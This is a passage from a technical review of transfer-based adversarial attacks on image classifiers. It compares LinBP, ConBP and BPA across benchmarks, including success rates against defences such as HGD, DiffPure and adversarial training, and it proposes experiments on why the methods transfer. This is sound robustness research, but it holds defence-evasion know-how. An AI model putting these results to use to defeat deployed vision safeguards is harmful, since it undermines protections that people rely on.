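On an ImageNet VGG-19, Wang and colleagues again found almost no benefit from LinBP. PGD's average success on nine targets was 14.1% with the true gradient, 15.0% with LinBP and 29.3% with BPA. With MI-FGSM, LinBP made no difference. Li and colleagues, including LinBP's inventors, later found a fairly modest gain in their 2023 benchmark, TA-Bench. For attacks crafted on an ImageNet VGG-19, LinBP raised I-FGSM's average success from 8.8% to 13.3% at the same budget. The large gain on VGG-19 may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10, or to the layers that Guo and colleagues chose there.

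The finding that BPA doubles the success rate on VGG-19 has less support, because only BPA's inventors have reported it. TA-Bench doesn't include BPA, and the 2026 benchmark tests it only on ResNet-50. A larger gain on VGG-19 than on ResNet-50 would make sense, though, because VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers for BPA to alter and ResNet-50 has one.

### A stronger back-end removes most of the gain

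TA-Bench compares more than 30 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each of ten networks serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. Five are convolutional networks, four are vision transformers, and one is MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The iterative attacks run for 100 steps of 1/255, and each target resizes and crops its input as it would in normal use. Li and colleagues tuned every method separately for each surrogate.

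Li and colleagues ran each method with plain I-FGSM and with a much stronger back-end, which they chose by searching over combinations of existing techniques. At every step, the stronger back-end adds random noise to the image, deletes random patches of the perturbation, and randomly resizes and shifts the result. It also uses a form of momentum. Like I-FGSM, it needs only one gradient per step.

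TA-Bench reports the accuracy that targets retain. Every target classified the original images correctly, so subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the transfer success rate. The averages for the three ReLU surrogates at an ε of 16/255 were:

| Back-end and gradient | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, true gradient | 23.0% | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| I-FGSM, LinBP | 49.0% | 30.3% | 18.6% |
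| I-FGSM, ConBP | 53.3% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Strong back-end, true gradient | 84.7% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| Strong back-end, LinBP | 84.6% | 75.1% | 38.9% |
| Strong back-end, ConBP | 85.9% | 74.9% | 53.6% |

With I-FGSM, both methods help on all three surrogates, and ConBP beats LinBP each time. This result comes from LinBP's inventors and agrees with the ranking Zhang and colleagues reported. With the stronger back-end, neither method changes the result by more than about a point on ResNet-50 or VGG-19, and both make it much worse on Inception-v3.

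The gains can't have disappeared because success rates were already near 100%. At 8/255, attacks from VGG-19 with the strong back-end alone succeeded only 51.7% of the time, yet LinBP and ConBP each added less than 0.2 points.

Li and colleagues had tuned the methods against the same networks they used as targets, so they repeated the test on 15 other networks at 8/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average accuracy of these new targets was 52.4% against the strong back-end alone, 53.0% with LinBP added and 51.7% with ConBP added.

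Earlier tests had suggested that the gains would persist with a better back-end. When Guo and colleagues added LinBP to an attack that combined momentum with DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, average success rose from 52.2% to 80.0% at an ε of 0.05. LinBP therefore still helped when the attack used one kind of random transformation, but apparently not when it used several together, at least on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The targets also differed, since the 2020 test used five convolutional networks, while at least half of the targets in TA-Bench are transformers or MLP-Mixer.

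BPA's gain also shrinks as the back-end improves, though nobody has tried it in TA-Bench's strongest setting. In 2023 tests with ResNet-50 at 8/255, Wang and colleagues combined BPA with two attacks that sample the surrogate's behaviour around the image: VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using 20 nearby images, and SSA, which randomly alters the image's frequency components.

| Back-end | True gradient | LinBP | BPA |
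|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 45.2% | 53.5% |
| SSA | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.5% |

BPA's improvement over the true gradient falls from about 19 points with PGD to 12 with VMI-FGSM and 13 with SSA. Its lead over LinBP is only about two points with SSA. Even so, BPA provides a gain that averaging over 20 nearby images does not.

LinBP's ranking against other methods also changes in TA-Bench. In 2020, LinBP outperformed the skip gradient method and the intermediate-level attack by wide margins. Among the ten methods in TA-Bench that alter the loss or the gradient calculation on ResNet-50, ConBP ranked third and LinBP sixth with I-FGSM at 16/255. NAA, which attacks the most influential hidden features, ranked first with a 69.6% success rate. Retraining the surrogate worked better. Plain I-FGSM on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 84.8%, using the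 true gradient and ReLU in both passes.

### Surrogates that have no ReLU

Many newer networks use smooth activations. ConvNeXt, MLP-Mixer and the vision transformers in TA-Bench use GELU, which is similar to SiLU, and EfficientNetV2 uses SiLU. ConBP is unnecessary on these surrogates because their derivatives are already continuous, and most of them have no max-pooling for BPA to change. LinBP still applies because the attacker can ignore a GELU on the backward pass as easily as a ReLU.

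The table shows LinBP's effect on six of the seven smooth surrogates at 16/255. The seventh, BEiT, followed the same pattern as ViT.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, true gradient | I-FGSM, LinBP | Strong back-end, true gradient | Strong back-end, LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 22.7% | 22.7% | 81.1% | 94.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 9.0% | 6.4% | 65.2% | 24.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 10.4% | 10.4% | 78.0% | 35.8% |
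| ViT | 17.8% | 15.7% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| DeiT | 19.5% | 18.0% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| Swin | 10.8% | 9.6% | 72.3% | 49.3% |

With I-FGSM, LinBP helped on all three ReLU surrogates and on none of the seven smooth ones. This would be expected if LinBP mainly fixes a problem specific to ReLU, either the jump in its derivative or the exact zeros. Consistent with this, LinBP's advantage mostly disappeared in white-box tests after its inventors replaced a ResNet-50's ReLUs with SiLU. The evidence is only suggestive, because the smooth surrogates differ from the older ReLU ones in far more than their activations.

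ConvNeXt is an exception. With the strong back-end, LinBP raised its success rate by more than 13 points, and at 8/255 the rate rose from 66.4% to 81.2%. On the 15 additional targets, LinBP on ConvNeXt was the most successful of the methods that alter the loss or gradient calculation. ConvNeXt's GELUs have no jump in their derivative and don't set whole ranges of inputs to exactly zero, so neither feature of ReLU can account for this gain. LinBP would restore the gradient that GELU mostly blocks at strongly negative inputs, but it would do the same in MLP-Mixer and Swin, where it greatly lowered success rates.

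An attacker therefore can't assume that LinBP will help on a new surrogate, and it may even hurt. Li and colleagues tuned LinBP on each surrogate, but it still did worse than the true gradient on most of them. The strong back-end's success rate, averaged over all ten surrogates at 16/255, was 77.3% without LinBP and 64.1% with it.

### Where the methods rank in 2026

BPA does better in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Wang, who led the benchmark, is also BPA's first author. The benchmark uses a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten steps of MI-FGSM at 16/255, and its twelve targets include four transformer-type networks and five defences. It does not test ConBP.

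| Target | MI-FGSM | With LinBP | With BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 96.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 47.5% | 84.9% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 41.4% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 22.7% | 50.2% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 44.0% | 75.1% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 37.2% | 65.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 19.9% | 76.3% |
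| Randomized smoothing | 27.4% | 27.9% | 33.2% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of the twelve | 33.1% | 42.1% | 64.0% |

LinBP helps greatly against VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but much less against Inception-v3 and hardly at all against ViT and PiT. BPA raises the success rate by at least 26 points on every undefended target. Both BPA and the true gradient succeed less often against transformers than against convolutional networks, but BPA's gain over the true gradient is similar for both kinds of target.

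BPA's lead over LinBP is far larger here than in the 2023 paper. The results against Inception-v3, all at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, show how much a method's apparent strength depends on the test:

| Test | Back-end | True gradient | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2020 | PGD with noise at every step | 48.5% | 83.7% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | PGD, ten steps | 36.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
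| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | MI-FGSM, ten steps | 37.4% | 47.5% | 84.9% |

The true gradient performs almost identically in the last two tests, yet LinBP's gain over it falls from 24 points to 10 while BPA's rises from 36 to 47. Momentum may suit BPA better than LinBP. The images also differ, since the 2023 test used only those that every target classified correctly, while the 2026 benchmark uses a standard set of 1,000 and counts every error. Neither difference obviously explains why the two gains moved in opposite directions, so the implementations may also have changed. BPA did better than LinBP in both tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

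In the benchmark's own ranking, which includes success on the surrogate, BPA averages 66.5% and places fourth among the 17 attacks on convolutional surrogates that modify the model or its backward pass. LinBP averages 46.6%, about the same as the skip gradient method, and ties for fourteenth. The top two attacks, DRA (86.4%) and AWT (74.4%), change the surrogate's weights. The third, LLTA (68.7%), randomly transforms the image and learns how much to weaken gradients in the residual branches. BPA is therefore the highest-ranked attack that changes only the derivatives in the backward pass.

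BPA is no longer near the top overall. About 20 of the 80 single-surrogate attacks in the benchmark's main tables have a higher average than BPA, excluding attacks that train an image generator. OPS, which applies many random transformations and perturbations to the image, is highest at 91.2%. MEF, which looks for images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, reaches 77.5%, and L2T, which learns a suitable mix of transformations during the attack, reaches 76.4%.

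These rankings don't make BPA obsolete. The benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten but not the number of gradients per step. Many of the higher-ranked attacks average several gradients at each step, whereas BPA with MI-FGSM computes one. An attacker could also combine BPA with random transformations, but the benchmark doesn't test combinations of attacks from different categories. TA-Bench's results for LinBP suggest that adding the separate gains is not a reliable way to estimate the combined gain.

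### Defended targets

BPA's success depends heavily on the kind of defence. Three defences in the 2026 benchmark, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. BPA gained 58 points against HGD, which uses a trained denoiser, and 16 to 18 against the other two. In the 2023 tests at 8/255, it roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success against HGD (from 16.6% to 34.3%) and JPEG compression (from 16.7% to 30.9%).

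Defences that train the classifier itself to withstand perturbations are much harder to beat. Against the adversarially trained network, BPA gained only 3.3 points and LinBP 0.7. The 40.6% baseline makes this network look weaker than it is. Even I-FGSM, which rarely transfers to the undefended transformers, scores 39.7% on it, so the network probably misclassifies most of the images counted as successes without any perturbation. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, also resisted the attacks well.

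TA-Bench gives a similar result for three newer adversarially trained networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ε of 8/255, their accuracy was 95.6% against I-FGSM, 95.3% against LinBP and 95.4% against ConBP. With the strong back-end, all three figures were about 94%. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate lowered accuracy to 86.4%, a much larger drop than any change to the derivatives caused.

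BPA's larger gains in the 2023 paper were against "adversarially trained" Inception-type targets, which had been trained on other models' adversarial examples. Such training protects mainly against transferred attacks that resemble those examples, whereas the networks in TA-Bench were trained to resist attacks that use their own gradients.

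## Testing noise reduction against agreement

The gains from altered derivatives shrink under stronger back-ends, which is a clue to what these derivatives do. They may remove noise from the surrogate's gradient or turn it towards the gradients of other models. Several experiments bear on this question, though none tested it directly.

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, take the noise-reduction view. They group LinBP with attacks that average gradients because they argue that skipping non-linear steps amounts to computing the gradient of a smoother surface. If they are right, LinBP's vector should resemble the surrogate's gradient averaged over nearby images, still raise the surrogate's loss reliably, and add little when the attacker already averages gradients. A narrower version is that LinBP only speeds up the search. Its advantage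 should then vanish once the attack has run long enough.

If the altered gradient helps because it agrees better with other models' gradients, it must remove features that are stable on the surrogate but absent from other models. Averaging gradients over nearby images wouldn't remove these features, so altering the gradient should still improve transfer when the attack also uses averaging. The attack might even become less effective against the surrogate as it fools target models more often.

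### Running the attack for longer

The main ImageNet test by Guo and colleagues was long enough to check this. At an ε of 0.05, 13 steps of 1/255 can move a pixel value to the edge of the budget, and the test ran for 300 steps. Attacks with either gradient fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate every time, but LinBP almost doubled average success on the targets. On CIFAR-10, success on the targets after 100 steps was 71.2% with the true gradient and 92.8% with LinBP, while success on the surrogate was almost complete with both.

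LinBP's transfer gain grew with the number of steps, from 3 points with one step to 37 with 300 on ImageNet, and from 15 with one step to 22 with 100 on CIFAR-10. If the gain came from faster search, it should have been largest in the shortest attacks. On the surrogate itself, though, LinBP's lead mostly disappeared in the longer white-box tests.

Extra steps also helped less than averaging in experiments by Wu and colleagues. When they used VGG-13 to attack DenseNet-121, replacing five steps with 100 smaller ones raised I-FGSM's success rate from 15.9% to 24.1%. Averaging raised it to 49.2% with the same 100 gradient computations.

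Speed therefore can't be the main source of the transfer gain, but noise reduction in the broader sense still could be. A white-box success rate of 100% means only that the source model misclassified every image. Two attacks that have both converged may have reached different peaks of the loss, and a less noisy gradient could lead to a broader peak that other models are more likely to share. The convergence theorem for LinBP doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single optimal example.

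### Attacks that already average

VMI-FGSM offers a better test. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, which introduced it in 2021, defines a correction at each step:

vₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇L(xₜ, y)

Each rᵢ is a random displacement, so vₜ is the average gradient in the image's neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image. The attacker adds vₜ to the next step's gradient, then adds the result to the running total that MI-FGSM keeps.

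With the momentum factor of 1 that Wang and colleagues used in 2023, most of the raw gradients cancel. Each is added to the total as the current gradient, then subtracted one step later as part of the correction. Ignoring the rescaling at each step, the total at the tenth step consists of nine neighbourhood averages and one raw gradient, while MI-FGSM's consists of ten raw gradients.

If altered derivatives mainly remove noise, they should help VMI-FGSM less than they help PGD or MI-FGSM. The table adds MI-FGSM and the skip gradient method to the ResNet-50 comparison from the previous section and gives the gains in percentage points.

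| Back-end | Success with true gradient | Gain from LinBP | Gain from BPA | Gain from skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 11.7 | 19.5 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.9% | 9.0 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 7.3 |

Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a stronger back-end leaves fewer failures for the altered gradient to fix. To correct roughly for this, we can divide each gain by the share of images on which the true gradient fails. LinBP's gain still halves, from 14% of those images with PGD to 7% with VMI-FGSM. BPA's gain changes little (24% and 21%), and the skip gradient method's rises slightly (11% and 12%).

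On PNASNet, LinBP added 9.2 points to the success rate with PGD but only 0.7 with VMI-FGSM. A ceiling effect can't fully explain the smaller gain, because the true gradient's success rate with VMI-FGSM was just 40.8%.

On ResNet-50, averaging seems to replace much of what LinBP does, as the noise explanation predicts, but much less of what BPA does. On VGG-19, BPA's gain was 15.2 points with PGD, 16.6 with MI-FGSM and 14.2 with VMI-FGSM, so it barely shrank. LinBP had almost no gain on that network to begin with. The skip gradient method's steady gain also counts somewhat against the idea, suggested by the analysis of shattered gradients, that this method works by reducing noise.

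BPA may therefore remove something other than noise. But VMI-FGSM's 20 samples per step may leave a lot of noise for BPA to remove, since Wu and colleagues found that transfer kept improving as they averaged over more copies. Repeating the comparison with several hundred samples per step would help distinguish these possibilities.

Guo and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for the noise explanation. With their randomized PGD and with DI²-FGSM, LinBP's average gains over the true gradient, in percentage points, were:

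| Back-end | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 24.1 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| PGD with noise at every step | 26.1 | 32.3 | 20.1 |
| DI²-FGSM with momentum | 19.3 | 27.7 | 19.0 |

The last column is not very informative, because LinBP succeeded about 97% of the time with every back-end at that budget. At a budget of 0.03, where no success rate was near 100%, LinBP improved on the true gradient by slightly more with randomized PGD than with I-FGSM. The added noise had already raised the true gradient's success rate from 22.2% to 29.8%, so LinBP's benefit was in addition to that of the noise.

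Randomized PGD is a weaker test of averaging than VMI-FGSM, though, because it computes only one gradient per step, and that gradient is as noisy as any other. Averaging happens only as the steps accumulate. The size of the added noise also matters, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

The strong back-end in Li and colleagues' TA-Bench also computes one gradient per step, but adding LinBP to it brought almost no improvement on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Perhaps LinBP mainly removes variation that appears when the image changes size or position. The back-end's random resizing and shifting would average out this variation, but pixel noise would barely reduce it.

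*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) gives some theoretical support for treating such transformations as noise reduction. It proves that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes the averaged gradient change more slowly, and that more noise slows the change further. The proof extends to other smooth noise distributions. Ordinary image augmentations may not meet the proof's conditions, but the paper reports that they smoothed gradient estimates in practice and improved transfer.

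According to the same paper, smoothing should reduce the effect of the surrogate's peculiarities, which is close to the agreement explanation. Resizing and shifting the input may remove both noise and features that only the surrogate uses from the attack direction. So although TA-Bench shows that LinBP and a heavily randomized attack are largely interchangeable on two surrogates, it does not show what they have in common.

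### Aiming for a chosen class

On ImageNet, a targeted attack has to make one chosen class score higher than the 999 others, so it needs much more accurate information about the network's scores than an untargeted attack does. Guo and colleagues ran both kinds with PGD at an ε of 16/255. The table gives success rates on the surrogate and average success rates on five other networks.

| Surrogate and gradient | Surrogate, untargeted | Other networks, untargeted | Surrogate, targeted | Other networks, targeted |
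|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, true | 100.0% | 59.5% | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 100.0% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| Inception-v3, true | 100.0% | 44.1% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Inception-v3, LinBP | 100.0% | 87.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

On Inception-v3, LinBP nearly doubled untargeted transfer but rarely made the surrogate predict a chosen class. A larger perturbation budget didn't help. LinBP's targeted success rate on the surrogate was 4.0% at 4/255, 6.1% at 8/255 and 4.3% at 16/255, while the true gradient reached 98.4% at 4/255.

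Noise reduction alone cannot easily explain this. Averaging a gradient over nearby images gives the true gradient of a smoothed version of the same loss, and an attacker who follows it should usually still reach a chosen class on the surrogate. LinBP's vector on Inception-v3 evidently contains large errors about how the pixels affect individual class scores, but it still points away from the true class, which is enough for an untargeted attack.

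Those errors moved the attack away from the surrogate's own function without bringing it closer to what other networks compute. Targeted success on them stayed at 0.3%, so LinBP's vector was a poor guide to the chosen class on both the surrogate and the other networks.

The ResNet-50 result is more encouraging for both explanations. LinBP remained effective on the surrogate and raised targeted transfer from 0.2% to 6.7%, with the highest rate, 13.4%, against DenseNet. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 surrogate, it raised targeted success from 98.8% to almost 100% on the surrogate and from 63.9% to 90.4% on the other networks. On ImageNet, the intermediate-level attack's targeted success on the surrogate fell to 28.0% for ResNet-50 and 2.0% for Inception-v3, and its targeted transfer stayed below 0.5% from both. In these ImageNet tests, targeted transfer improved substantially only when the attack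 remained effective on its own surrogate.

It is unclear why LinBP fails on Inception-v3 in particular. Guo and colleagues say that they rescaled the gradients of networks with several branches "in a similar spirit" to those of ResNets, but give no details for Inception-v3. TA-Bench also found LinBP harmful on Inception-v3 when combined with the strong back-end, so the altered gradient may be unusually inaccurate for this network.

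Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem on an ImageNet VGG-19. After 300 steps of PGD at 8/255, the average targeted success rate on nine targets was 2.1% with the true gradient, 1.8% with LinBP and 10.0% with BPA. They suggest that LinBP's constant derivative makes the gradient imprecise. BPA, whose gates vary with each unit's input, may keep more of the information that distinguishes classes. Targeted success on the surrogate would have tested this explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

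### Measuring the angle between gradients

The most direct test would be to measure whether the altered gradient has a higher cosine similarity to a target model's gradient than the true gradient does. No published study appears to report this comparison for LinBP, ConBP or BPA. The nearest evidence comes from measurements of other vectors.

Wu and colleagues showed that averaging the surrogate's gradient brings it closer to the target's, but they did not alter any derivatives. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares MI-FGSM with MI-CWA, an attack designed to find weaknesses common to several surrogates. The average cosine between the gradients of the surrogates and those of unseen models was 0.024 with MI-FGSM and 0.032 with MI-CWA. Both measurements used the same models, so the higher cosine presumably comes from the images at which the gradients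 were taken.

These cosines are small but not negligible, because two random directions in the space of a colour image's roughly 150,000 values typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. An experiment on altered gradients should therefore produce small cosines with small differences between them, and would need enough images to measure them precisely.

*RobustBlack* shows that the measurement is practical. For every pair of models, it computes the cross-entropy gradients of the surrogate and the target at each of 1,000 ImageNet images and averages their cosine similarity. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust models differed greatly in size and architecture. This matches the paper's transfer results and is good evidence that agreement matters when choosing a surrogate, but it doesn't show that altering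 a surrogate's derivatives increases agreement.

The closest theoretical counterpart concerns the skip gradient method. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) uses AAI, a measure from the work that introduced the intrinsic adversarial attack, to compare that method's vector with the direction that moves an image away from the data distribution of its true class. It argues that weakening the residual branches improves this alignment and therefore transfer. AAI doesn't involve any particular target's gradient. It could stand in for agreement with an average target if all accurate models fail in roughly the same direction away from the data, but that is an assumption.

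Huang and Kong instead measured how much their attack's direction differs from the surrogate's true gradient. Their attack uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the actual one. On a ResNet-50, 68% of entries had the same sign as the true gradient with a straight path, and 58% did with a random one. If all entries had the same size, a 58% match would keep only 16% of the true gradient's first-order gain. Yet they report that their attacks transferred better than LinBP. A direction can evidently differ greatly from the gradient at one image and still be useful, so measuring this difference alone for LinBP or BPA would not settle the question.

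### Why the two answers overlap

The earlier estimate for CIFAR-10 models showed that removing the surrogate's noise can raise gradient similarity without making the models more alike. An experiment can still separate noise from lasting differences between the models.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts. One, of length 1, also appears in the target's gradient. Another, of length 2, is stable across nearby images but peculiar to the surrogate. The third, of length 3, is noise that averaging removes. The target's gradient has the same make-up, with its own peculiar part and its own noise. The cosines are then:

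| Surrogate's vector | Both gradients at one image | Both averaged over nearby images |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Altered to remove only noise | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Altered to remove only the stable peculiar part | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Removing noise from the surrogate's gradient and removing the surrogate's stable peculiarities both raise the cosine at a single image, so we can't tell from a higher cosine which one the attacker has done. Averaging the gradients distinguishes them because it already removes the noise. After averaging, an alteration that removes only noise no longer raises the cosine, while one that removes the stable peculiarities raises it more than before.

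*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* offers a different way to unite the explanations, arguing that LinBP, gradient averaging and ten other methods all reduce interactions between parts of a perturbation. The interaction between two parts is the loss increase from applying both, minus the sum of the increases from applying each alone. With more parts, the paper averages this difference over different combinations of the others. On this account, perturbations that depend on the combined effect of many pixels exploit details of one network and transfer poorly. Directly penalizing interactions also improved transfer, which is stronger evidence for this account than a correlation.

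The three-unit network from the earlier sections doesn't follow this pattern. When each input changes by 0.5, LinBP's perturbation raises the output by 1.15. Its two changes raise the output by 0.10 and 0.65 when applied separately, so the interaction is 0.40. The true gradient's perturbation raises the output by 0.75, and its two changes separately raise it by 0.50 and 0.65, so the interaction is −0.40. LinBP increases the interaction because its two changes together open unit 2. This example shows that ignoring ReLUs doesn't automatically reduce interactions, but one small, untrained network isn't enough to refute a claim about trained ones.

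The paper also includes a proof that multi-step attacks create larger interactions and transfer less well than single-step ones. But in the ImageNet experiments by Wu and colleagues, multi-step attacks transferred better for most pairs of networks. Even if interactions do fall with LinBP, either less noise or greater agreement could be the cause, so the fall wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

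An experiment could decide between noise reduction and greater agreement between the models by using the 1,000-image procedure from *RobustBlack*, with ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as surrogates. For each image, it would compute the surrogate's true and altered gradients and the target's gradient, each at the image itself and averaged over the same few hundred noisy copies. If the altered gradient's higher cosine similarity to the target's gradient disappears after averaging, noise reduction explains it. If it remains, that would point to greater agreement between the models.

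Two further measurements would make the result easier to interpret. The first is the cosine between the altered gradient and the surrogate's own averaged gradient, which should rise if the alteration removes noise. The second is the share of the target's total absolute gradient in entries where the signs match, which is relevant because the attacks use only signs. Both should cover images from several stages of the attack. Including Inception-v3, where LinBP loses targeted control, would also show whether LinBP's cosine to the surrogate's averaged gradient is low there.
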